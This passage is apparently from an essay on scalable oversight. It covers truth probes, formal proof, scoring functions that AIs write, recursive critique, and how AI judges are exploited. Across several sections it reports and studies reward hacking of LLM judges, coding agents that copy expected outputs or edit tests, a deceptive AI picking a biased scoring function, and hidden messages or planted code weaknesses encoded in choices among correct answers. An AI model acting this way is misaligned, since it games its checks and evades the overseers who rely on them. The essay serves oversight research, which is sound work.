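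4. Adjust the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions: (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss grows when the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that answers 50–50 to everything. Training uses no true/false labels. Burns and colleagues expected this to work because they thought few features of a model other than truth would be consistent in this way.

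In the first tests, across ten sets of questions and five models, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers misled one model by showing it a series of wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the consistency condition perfectly. For example, let p⁺ be 1 and p⁻ be 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Spain?" both have 14 letters, so this probe assigns "yes" a probability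 of 1 for both.

Their second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without becoming less consistent. Replacing the probabilities of a claim and its negation with 1 minus their values reverses the probe's answer to that question. This doesn't change the loss, if the loss is corrected slightly to treat high and low probabilities alike.

A probe that gets every question wrong is exactly as consistent across claims and their negations as one that gets every question right. To work around this, Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with both possible labellings of a probe's answers and reported the higher figure. They also suggested using claims joined by "and" to tell the two probes apart. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. A probe that reverses everything rejects A but accepts "A and B", which is a contradiction. Similarly, a scoring function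 that rewards only false conclusions never gives high scores to both a claim and its negation, but it would fail a test that compares several claims at once.

The theorems show that misleading probes exist, but they don't show that training produces them. The probes in CCS are simple formulas that can't represent every property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three models, mainly Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the probes were supposed to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added the word "Banana" to half of the texts at random and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many had learned to detect perfectly which word had been added.

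In another experiment, each text included a fictional expert's opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted the expert's opinion instead of the review's. A subtler version included a character who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave her answers about companies and did well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked a character's beliefs. In the experiment with the expert, they may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in two places.

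Consistency seems to have contributed little even where CCS worked. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency and looks for the most prominent pattern in the activations made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the word at the end, but the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

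Stricter consistency rules might exclude trivial features such as the random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the rules would isolate what the model itself knows. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different people, political groups and cultures believe, and those beliefs can satisfy the same rules.

Argument scoring has an advantage over CCS, which relied on consistency alone, because it also uses human judgments of individual steps. But if designers chose scoring functions only for their low wiggle room, they would get whichever consistent function was easiest to find, as with CCS, and it might have nothing to do with truth.

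### Formal proof

Formal proof leaves the least room for a claim and its negation to both score highly. The author writes every step in an exact language, and a program checks that each one follows from the axioms by fixed rules. As a scoring function, the program gives full marks to a valid proof and zero to anything else. If the axioms are consistent and the program works correctly, a statement and its negation can't both have a proof. An AI can't raise its score by writing persuasively, because no step depends on a reviewer's opinion.

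The axioms still need human judgment. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. He also proved that such a system can neither prove nor disprove some mathematical statements. If the axioms contain a contradiction, the usual rules of logic allow a proof of every statement, whereas a flaw in a scoring function for argument networks might affect only a few topics.

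Barstad is agnostic about how far formal proof can extend beyond mathematics and software. He suspects that people rarely formalise their reasoning because it takes too much time, which could change if AIs did the work. An argument network could also combine formal proofs about how a program behaves with a few less formal steps about why that behaviour is what people want.

Those looser steps matter because a formal statement may not match what its author meant. Suppose the claim is that the 50,000-line program never deletes a customer's file. An AI translates this as "the program never calls the operating system's delete command" and proves it. Another AI, arguing for the opposite conclusion, proves that "for some input, a file that had contents ends up empty". Both proofs are valid because the program can empty a file by overwriting it. The two formal statements don't contradict each other,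 but a customer who reads them as "my files are safe" and "my files are not safe" sees perfect scores for both a claim and its negation.

Reviewers therefore have to check the translation, although this is usually much less work than checking the proof. Designers could also require the formal version of not-x to be the exact negation of the formal version of x, so that only one side could have a proof. But if they chose the sentence about the delete command as their version of x, the checker would certify a program that empties customers' files.

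## Evaluating the scoring function itself

In Barstad's plan, AIs would write the scoring functions as well as the arguments, because a very capable AI might be better than any person at judging when people are hard to fool. But an AI that could write any function could pass the test for wiggle room by submitting a copy of itself that consistently favours its preferred conclusions.

Barstad therefore proposes scoring the scoring functions. AIs would compete to write functions with low wiggle room and wide reach, within rules set by people, while other AIs looked for faults in each one. He sees three possible explanations when a function never gives high scores to contradictory conclusions:

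- It reliably picks out cases in which people judge well.
- It is intelligent enough to form its own view of each question, and scores arguments to match.
- Its author built in a bias towards certain conclusions.

More than one explanation can apply to the same function, but only good human judgment makes a high score a reason to believe the conclusion. Barstad wants the rules to make low wiggle room so hard to achieve through intelligence or built-in bias that it becomes strong evidence of good judgment. Suppose 100 possible functions pass the test, and 20 of them do so by tracking good judgment. If the rules exclude 75 of the other 80, the trustworthy share rises from 20% to 80%. However, an AI chooses which function to submit, and a deceptive AI would pick one of the five untrustworthy functions that remain.

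### Limiting what an AI may write

Barstad suggests several restrictions, which he hopes will work together.

| Restriction | What it should exclude | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short code and little computing power | Intelligence and detailed bias | There is no room to reason about a topic or list favoured conclusions |
| A fixed list of permitted questions | Bias | The function can't ask whether a step supports a particular conclusion |
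| Human-made building blocks | Intelligence and bias | The AI can only combine parts that people have approved |
| Hiding the topic | Intelligence and bias | No part of the function can tell what the argument is for |

A short program can't contain a model of human judgment either. Barstad would let the function call outside systems that predict reviewers' answers, without counting those systems' code towards the length limit. The function would then need much less code of its own to use human judgment than to replace it.

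The scoring function might be allowed 40 questions about a step, such as "Is it clear how this statement should be interpreted?" The list would exclude "Does this step conclude that P and NP are different?" because the function could use the answer to mark down one side. If people can't write a complete list, AIs could propose questions, with a filter to reject any that reviewers would be predicted to find more suspicious than a set of approved examples. Barstad expects a small quota to discourage bias, since a question aimed at one topic would take the place of a general question that the function needs.

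If the scoring function is made of building blocks, people might write most of it and let the AI set only a few numbers. They could also hide the argument's topic by giving each part of the function as little information as possible. For example, the part that combines the scores of the steps doesn't need to see their text. To test whether the topic is hidden, people could ask other AIs to guess it from the data each part receives.

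Barstad would also reward a rival AI for showing that a simpler function gives the same results on all but a few conclusions, since the extra code may exist only to change the results for those few. A function's author could lose points if the function gives a high score to an argument for a conclusion that can be shown to be false, such as a wrong prediction of a program's output. The AIs that write arguments would lose nothing for being wrong, so they would have good reason to look for such failures.

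These restrictions apply to the scoring function but not to the systems it calls. A system that predicts whether people will accept a step has to read the step, and its code can be any length. If that system is biased, every scoring function that uses it may have the same bias. People would have to test the prediction systems separately, which is difficult when they don't want to show reviewers the text.

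### Comparing two permitted functions

To check whether the restrictions work, Barstad would repeat the search for contradictions one level up:

1. People define a set of permitted scoring functions.
2. AIs look for two functions in this set, F and G, that each have low wiggle room.
3. They then look for an argument for x that gets a high score from F, and an argument for not-x that gets a high score from G.

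If they find such a pair, at least one function gave a high score to an argument for a false conclusion. Low wiggle room is then not enough reason to trust a function from this set.

For much of the twentieth century, for example, most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that one species does live there and causes many stomach ulcers. In a hypothetical test run in 1975, with invented figures, an AI can choose only which reviewers' predicted answers count. An argument's score is the percentage of those reviewers predicted to accept its weakest step, and the pass mark is 90.

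Function F uses doctors, and function G uses bacteriologists. Suppose every argument that bacteria cause ulcers needs the first step below, every argument against this claim needs the second, and the other steps are uncontroversial.

| Step | Doctors who accept it (F) | Bacteriologists who accept it (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria can live in the stomach | 4% | 95% |
| No bacteria can live in the stomach | 97% | 3% |

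F gives the best argument against bacteria a 97 and the best argument for them a 4. G gives the same arguments a 3 and a 95. Neither function gives high scores to arguments on both sides of this question, but they support opposite conclusions.

The test shows that the choice of reviewers decides the result, so people know which rule to change, but it doesn't show which function is wrong. They could require both groups to accept every step, which would lower the scores to 3 and 4. This would remove the contradiction but leave the question unanswered. If the original rules had allowed only doctors, the AIs would have found no contradiction, and the false conclusion would have passed.

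Barstad expects that if the restrictions work, most permitted functions will reach the same conclusions, even about things nobody can safely test. He also expects them to agree more as the restrictions get stricter. But stricter restrictions also leave fewer functions, which are more likely to agree by chance. Suppose five functions favour x and five favour not-x. If a restriction removes seven of them at random, there is a one in six chance that the remaining three all agree.

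He also predicts, more usefully, that restrictions people have more confidence in will produce more convergence. Researchers could compare a promising restriction with an irrelevant one that excludes just as many functions, such as a rule that the code must have an even number of lines. They could also compare whole sets of rules. If people aren't sure how strict to be about code length or permitted questions, they could define a range of acceptable rules and have AIs look for contradictions between functions allowed by any rules in that range.

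### Whether selective errors need more code

Barstad argues for rewarding simplicity because a function that is wrong only about selected topics is harder to write than one that is right throughout. He compares the selectively wrong function to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons, which would be harder to make than an ordinary bowl. A misleading function would have to be right wherever people can check it and wrong on the chosen topic, even though none of its parts can detect the topic.

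Because claims are connected, a scoring function that accepts a false claim about how a program behaves must also block the many arguments that would expose the error, including some that seem unrelated. Each exception probably takes extra code, which lowers the function's score for brevity.

According to Barstad, an AI that wanted to deceive people would need a misleading scoring function that was simpler than the honest one under most of the rules people might reasonably have chosen. If the two functions were equally simple, both would be permitted, and the search one level up could find that they support opposite conclusions.

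Human bias can make the misleading function simpler. Suppose that in 1975 all the reviewers, including the bacteriologists, had shared the doctors' belief. The shortest function might be "pass an argument if at least 90% of reviewers would accept every step", which passes the false conclusion about ulcers. To reject that conclusion, the function would need to add "but ignore their answers about bacteria in the stomach". The correct function is now the longer one, so a reward for short code works against it. All the permitted functions might then pass the same false conclusion.

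Barstad's penalty for false predictions could help in this case, because researchers can take tissue from a patient's stomach and look for bacteria. The exception might then make up for the points lost by adding it. A short general rule about when people are unreliable might also correct the error without mentioning bacteria. But neither remedy is certain to work, and the penalty can't help when the only decisive experiment is dangerous or would take fifty years.

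The simplicity argument is therefore much better at excluding errors that an AI adds on purpose than errors that people already make. Wentworth asked Barstad why rules written by people would make scoring functions trustworthy if those people don't understand what they are doing. Barstad answered that convergence would show whether the rules worked, but the ulcer example shows that functions can also converge on a mistake people share.

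### What people still have to judge

Barstad describes hierarchies with up to four levels of scoring functions, in which each level scores the one below and people write the function at the top. Extra levels change what people have to judge, but they don't remove the need for human judgment. People still have to decide which restrictions are sensible, choose examples of good steps and unsuspicious questions, and review enough real steps to test the prediction systems. They also have to judge whether the AIs are searching for contradictions as hard as they can.

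These tasks could be easier than checking a particular argument, because people can do them once, slowly, and reuse the results. They can also discuss a rule about permitted questions without reading anything written to manipulate them. But if predicted reviewers also decide which questions are suspicious, a misconception that affects how people judge steps may also affect how they judge questions about those steps.

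### Recursive reward modelling

Barstad's hierarchy is untested, but the broader idea of using AI to help evaluate AI predates it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns from people's feedback to predict how they would rate an AI's behaviour, and developers use its predictions to train the AI. In the recursive version, each AI trained this way helps people evaluate the next, more capable one.

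It would take a person a long time to read and rate every fantasy novel that an AI writes. Simpler assistants, also trained with reward modelling, could help people rate the novels by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Similarly, an assistant could check whether the experiments in an AI-written research paper were done correctly.

This works only if each assistant's task is easier and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. The assistants must also cover every important aspect of the result. If no assistant checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, training may produce well-written novels with senseless endings. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another point out what it leaves out.

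Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one level of assistants to the next. Suppose the first assistant is wrong 1% of the time. After ten levels, the error rate reaches about 58% if each level multiplies it by 1.5, but falls to about 0.1% if each level multiplies it by 0.8. Leike and colleagues hope that using several agents together, or training agents to look for mistakes, will keep errors from growing. If so, people could argue by induction that the whole series of agents is safe, with the safety of each agent following from the safety of the one before.

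### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluating a critique is easier than writing one. The study recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some answered a question directly. Others acted as critics, reading two of those answers with the reasoning behind them and then giving their own. A second-level critic then read two critiques and the original answers, and answered the same question.

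Accuracy rose at each level, but a second-level critic uses the work of four other people. Wen and colleagues therefore also took majority votes among answers and among critiques, using about the same total work.

| Exam | One person's answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
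| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual patterns | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Voting also produces most of the improvement over a single answer. Second-level critiques did at most four percentage points better than a vote among critiques, a difference of fewer than three questions on each 64-question exam. Third-level critiques raised accuracy to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, again fewer than three questions ahead of voting at the level below. These results fit the theory that critiques get easier to evaluate at higher levels, but the evidence is weak.

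Wen and colleagues then had people judge the work of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder questions. They removed any question that a model always got right or always got wrong.

| Exam and model | AI's first answers | People alone | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People judging second-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
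| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who read the AI's answers did better than both the AI and people working alone, although in the last row they beat the AI by only one question. Critiques helped further in three of the four cases. The final level lowered accuracy in three cases, so adding levels did not keep making the task easier.

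AI models gained little from critiquing their own work. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, its critiques reached the right answer 98% of the time when both answers under review were right, 56% when one was right, and only 1% when both were wrong. Two more levels of review barely changed that last figure. The models in this experiment were small for their time and are now old, but the results show how a mistake that appears in both answers can persist through several rounds of review.

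### Checking the reasons of a proof checker

Developers have since trained models to critique critiques. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and checks them. One model, the verifier, lists a proof's problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is mostly sound with small errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

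Experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score, provided it used the right format. The verifier could therefore get the full reward without finding the real mistake. For example, if a proof deserved 0 because of a mistake in its third line, the verifier could give it 0 for an imaginary mistake in the tenth.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its score. They trained the meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. An analysis with the right score but only imaginary problems now earned no reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.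 However, part of that increase could reflect analyses that fit the meta-verifier's biases, rather than better analyses.

One model was trained to write proofs and evaluate its own proofs. The proof's score made up 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of the self-evaluation made up the other 24%.

| Proof | Self-evaluation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
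| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, for the right reasons | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The model gains by admitting a flaw it can't fix, and gains more by fixing it.

As the proofs got harder, it took experts longer to score them. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
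2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis finds a valid problem, the label is 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The procedure relies on the same idea as recursive critique, that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

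The meta-verifier protects against invented flaws but not missed ones. It is instructed to accept the error analysis in any evaluation that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. When experts provide the labels, a verifier that approves a bad proof loses reward. With automatic labels, the only protection is to run the verifier many times. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognise that type of flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the verifier is then trained to approve similar proofs.

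The finished system used up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 checks of each proof. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so their scores are better evidence than the meta-verifier's ratings. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. When the system didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own work.

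Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like" because one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique. But unlike Bob in a debate, the meta-verifier gets no reward for finding a flaw that the verifier missed.

### What later systems check against

Researchers have since tried several ways to base such checks on something other than another model's opinion. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests verifiers on advanced proofs and uses a meta-verifier to compare their analyses with experts' annotations. The meta-verifier is not allowed to grade the proofs. Because the annotations record whether each proof is correct, the comparison can catch a verifier that reports no errors in a bad proof, whereas Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier would accept that report. But experts have to annotate every proof first.

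*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels proofs by combining agreement among several language models with human checks. This resembles Barstad's idea of trusting prediction systems only when they converge. The human checks provide some protection if the models share a mistake. Verifiers trained on these labels became more accurate on proofs written in different styles.

A formal checker can replace human labels for some material. *LeanPRM* (October 2026) describes verifiers trained on 10,634 proofs in ordinary language, with every step labelled using Lean. These verifiers did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained the same way on PRM800K, a large set of human ratings of steps in mathematical solutions. Lean is used only to prepare the training data, so the trained verifier can still make mistakes. The study didn't include a verifier trained on the same proofs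 with labels from an AI judge, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from Lean. All the faulty steps were Claude's mistakes, which may not include every kind of error that a verifier should catch.

Another approach is to make critics supply evidence that is easy to check. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weak model's critiques can improve a stronger model's work, but that reliable improvement depends on the quality of the critiques. It therefore filters out poor critiques before training on the rest. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is stricter and counts a critique only if it comes with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failed test, that a checker can confirm within a fixed budget.

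An input that makes the 50,000-line program delete a customer's file would be a witness against the claim that it never does. A critic may also object that a question is ambiguous or that an important step has no justification. But if a false argument is obfuscated, the critic can't find the flaw and so has no witness.

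## How AI judges and scoring functions are exploited

Training rewards an AI for whatever its judge accepts. An AI can exploit this by giving wrong or even empty answers that the judge mistakes for correct ones. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, when a task has many acceptable answers, the AI can choose among them to serve its own goals. A more accurate judge would prevent only the first kind of exploitation.

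### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose an AI learning to solve hard mathematics problems solves 20% of those it attempts, and the judge assesses every real attempt correctly. But 1% of the AI's responses are an empty phrase with no solution, which the judge accepts 80% of the time. In a simple model of training, each round scales the share of each type of response in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. The ratio of empty phrases to real attempts then quadruples every round.

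| Rounds of training | Responses that are empty phrases | Responses the judge accepts | Responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 22% | 19% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% | 17% |
| 3 | 39% | 44% | 12% |
| 4 | 72% | 63% | 6% |
| 5 | 91% | 75% | 2% |

The AI's reward more than triples while its accuracy falls almost to zero. The AI doesn't have to plan this or know that the judge has a flaw. On easier problems, where the judge accepts 70% of real attempts, the empty phrase has only a small advantage and makes up about 2% of responses after five rounds.

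The judge's accuracy also falls, from about 99% to about 27%. It is high at first because empty phrases are rare, and it drops because the responses change while the judge stays the same. High accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will remain accurate in training.

### Predicting which mistakes training will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested whether developers can predict this kind of failure. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with seven other language models as judges. Each judge received the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it. The six judges whose accuracy they measured classified about 93–99% of the model's ordinary answers correctly.

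Earlier research had found that such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as stray symbols, random characters or a bare assertion of correctness. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 such patterns and, before training, tested an example of each on every judge, using 471 problems. One judge accepted each example on at most 0.4% of the problems. Others accepted some examples on 60–90% of the problems. The largest judge accepted one example on 85% of the problems but almost never accepted the others.

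A pattern earns rewards only if the AI produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied these two rates together, and then by the 256 responses in each training step. They called the result exposure, which is the number of rewarded responses to expect per step at the start of training. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Pattern | Share of the AI's responses | Judge accepts | Rewarded responses per step |
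|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 1.0 |
| B | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| C | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

The AI produces A most often, and the judge accepts C most often, but training should find B first.

Without intervention, the model produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns, in amounts that varied between runs, to the examples used to fine-tune the model before the main training. They then measured how often the model produced each pattern and recorded their predictions.

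In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit its judge. Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, and did six new runs with only two patterns added. The model learned to exploit its judge in all ten. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first pattern the model found in training.

| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | AI's production rate alone |
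|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 with two patterns added | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Exposure did best in every set, although Lyu and colleagues chose the runs in the last two rows so that exposure would disagree with one of the other measures. The acceptance rate alone did much better on an easier task, distinguishing the patterns that training exploited from those it did not. Given one pattern of each kind from the main runs with the first four judges, it ranked the exploited one higher 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure.

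A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the model would learn to exploit it. One judge, which its developers had made by training another judge further to check answers, was 98% accurate, compared with 93% for the original. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same problem. If an empty response is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, its reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average, compared with about 0.5 if the judge accepts six of the eight. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole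 contrast. But if difficulty explains most of the contrast, judges are easiest to exploit on the problems for which developers most need them.

Blocking a pattern gave little protection. In two 300-step runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that had emerged in training, and another emerged only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first. Exposure doesn't predict these later patterns because it describes the model before training. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that if developers fix each exploit as they notice it, they will probably leave the ones that are harder to notice.

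These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the patterns. Three comparison runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. Exposure also covers only patterns that somebody has listed, and a more capable AI might find a flaw that isn't on the list.

### Judges facing unfamiliar responses

An AI can exploit a judge without training by producing many responses and keeping one that the judge accepts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows this with judges that decide whether a model's reply to a harmful request is itself harmful. Researchers use these judges to measure how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards. Earlier tests found that the judges agreed closely with people, but those tests did not account for how attacks distort a model's replies.

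The study compared four judges with human ratings of 6,642 replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges on average did only slightly better than that. Changing how sure a judge had to be before calling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem.

One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm after 1,000 tries. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

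Using several judges at once didn't help much either. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. For three of the four judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on replies that the others all got wrong. This is a problem for Barstad's suggestion that people trust predictions of human judgment when several systems agree on them.

These figures understate how accurate the judges would be in ordinary use, because the sample contains only replies that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. That excludes most of the plain refusals, which are easy to assess. But replies that one judge has flagged are a reasonable stand-in for those a judge would receive from an AI that is searching for high scores.

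### A judge that caught the cheating

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, found that a model can judge very well whether another model has cheated. They gave AI coding agents 154 hard programming problems and, for each one, a file containing most of the tests. An agent could cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program or by editing the tests. The judge, GPT-5, read each problem and the agent's final program.

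On the 145 unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. It did better than the usual check, which is to run the program on tests the agent hasn't seen. In three cases, an agent's shortcut passed those tests without solving the problem in general.

The other nine problems were ambiguous, for example because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the instructions. GPT-5 made two errors of each kind on these, although nearly all of them were debatable. OpenAI's coding agent also cheated more on the ambiguous problems, copying in expected outputs on 44% of them compared with 0.7% of the others, because some were almost impossible to pass honestly.

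The evidence for the judge's reliability is weaker than it appears. Gabor and colleagues compared judges on only 12 examples of cheating, and their reported rates imply that about four of these were on unambiguous problems. A judge that missed one case in five would still have a 41% chance of catching all four. People also reviewed few of the programs that no automatic check had flagged, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger programs, and they cite a study in which judges did substantially worse on them.

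The agents hadn't trained against GPT-5, so nothing had pushed them towards the kinds of cheating that it overlooks. A judge that is good at recognising familiar tricks can still have flaws that agents would learn to exploit if they trained against it. *EvilGenie* is good evidence for using a strong model to look for cheating, but it doesn't show that developers could safely use the same model's verdicts as a reward.

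### Correct answers chosen for hidden reasons

Most real tasks have many acceptable answers, such as the different ways to write a working program or to order a set of experiments. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) points out that a misaligned AI could give only correct answers and still do harm through its choice among them. For example, it could always write the version of a program that leaves the most openings for a later attack.

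An AI could also use its choices to send hidden messages. If a task has eight equally good answers, choosing one of them can convey three bits. A thousand such choices can convey 3,000 bits, enough for a message of about 375 characters that another copy of the AI could read.

Pfau and Irving consider tasks where no single bad answer would be a catastrophe, but many answers serving the same hidden aim might add up to one. They distinguish the visible reward, R, which training measures, from a secret reward, S, which the AI would increase if it could. They want a training method that keeps the average R close to the best achievable and stops the AI from using its remaining freedom to raise S, even though the developers don't know what S is.

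Another of their examples is an AI that gives sound research advice but never mentions what researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this AI is simply underperforming. A judge who compared its advice with a version that mentioned the oversight could see that the second was better, so the fault would show up in R. The commenter thought a critic could deal with such cases if people can recognise a problem once someone points it out. The reply was that people may be able to recognise any single catastrophic step but not a plan spread over many steps, especially if nobody can review all the earlier steps.

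### A game that removes favourites

Rewarding the AI for varying its answers at random is one possible remedy, but the AI can vary irrelevant details, such as variable names in a program, while always making the same harmful choice. Choosing perfectly at random among all good answers would solve this, but Pfau and Irving expect that to be too hard to compute in most cases.

They propose a zero-sum game instead, in which one player wins exactly when the other loses:

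1. Bob secretly sorts the possible answers to a task into "evil" ones and allowed ones. He can sort them however he likes, and the labels need not reflect real harm.
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing how Bob has sorted them.
3. If her answer is allowed, she wins.
4. If her answer is "evil", Bob wins if he can produce an allowed answer that scores about as well. Otherwise, Alice wins.

The last step protects Alice when she gives the only good answer, because Bob then has nothing to offer in its place.

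Suppose there are ten equally good answers and Alice always gives the seventh. Bob labels it "evil", offers the third instead, and wins every time. His best strategy is to allow only one answer and label the other nine "evil". If Alice favours some answers over others, he allows one she gives less often, and she wins less than a tenth of the time. She does best by giving all ten equally often, which wins her a tenth of the games whichever answer Bob allows and leaves her with no favourite that could serve a secret goal.

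To draw any conclusion about safety, Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This would be true if every bad program were a good program with a hidden weakness that someone could remove without lowering its score much. At least half of Alice's answers would then be good, provided each bad answer had its own good counterpart. If nine flawed programs were all variations on one sound program, Alice would write a flawed one 90% of the time.

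Pfau and Irving call this "at least half" goal weak, and its value depends on what the AI is trying to do. If an attack needs 20 separate weaknesses that fit together, and each has an independent 50% chance of appearing, the attack succeeds about once in a million attempts. If any one weakness is enough, at least one of the 20 is almost certain to appear.

The argument about equal choice also assumes unlimited computing power, which leads the game to the same perfect randomness that Pfau and Irving consider too hard to compute. They hope the game will be more practical if Bob must use short prompts to sort answers. For example, he might choose the prompt "draw on this particular paper", and an answer would count as "evil" if a language model found it less likely with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from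 that kind of variety. The restriction works only if short prompts can describe every kind of harm that matters. Bob and Alice must also not share hidden aims, or they could cooperate to avoid exploring certain answers.

The commenter also doubted that the game could ever do better than half. If Bob's prompts were about real harm, he could reverse them and label the harmless answers "evil", which would sometimes push even a well-behaved Alice to do harm. The reply was that most prompts have nothing to do with safety and that answers serving many harmful aims at once would usually be visibly bad, but that keeping the total probability of harm low would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden weaknesses in code. The more realistic aim is to make it hard for Alice to serve the same hidden goal across tasks.

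The commenter preferred to train the AI to stay close to what a skilled person would write, which discourages choices that look strange to people. The objection was that this needs a supply of human work during training and limits the AI to roughly human ability.

Neither idea has been tested directly. Pfau and Irving's post proposes a test that would teach a model to write insecure code and then check whether the game brings the number of weaknesses back to normal. UK AISI lists a simple benchmark for this problem among the projects on which it knows of no earlier work.

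Debate leaves an AI similar freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that transcripts that lead to the same correct verdict can differ in what else they convey to the judge.

### Why a contradiction test misses free choices

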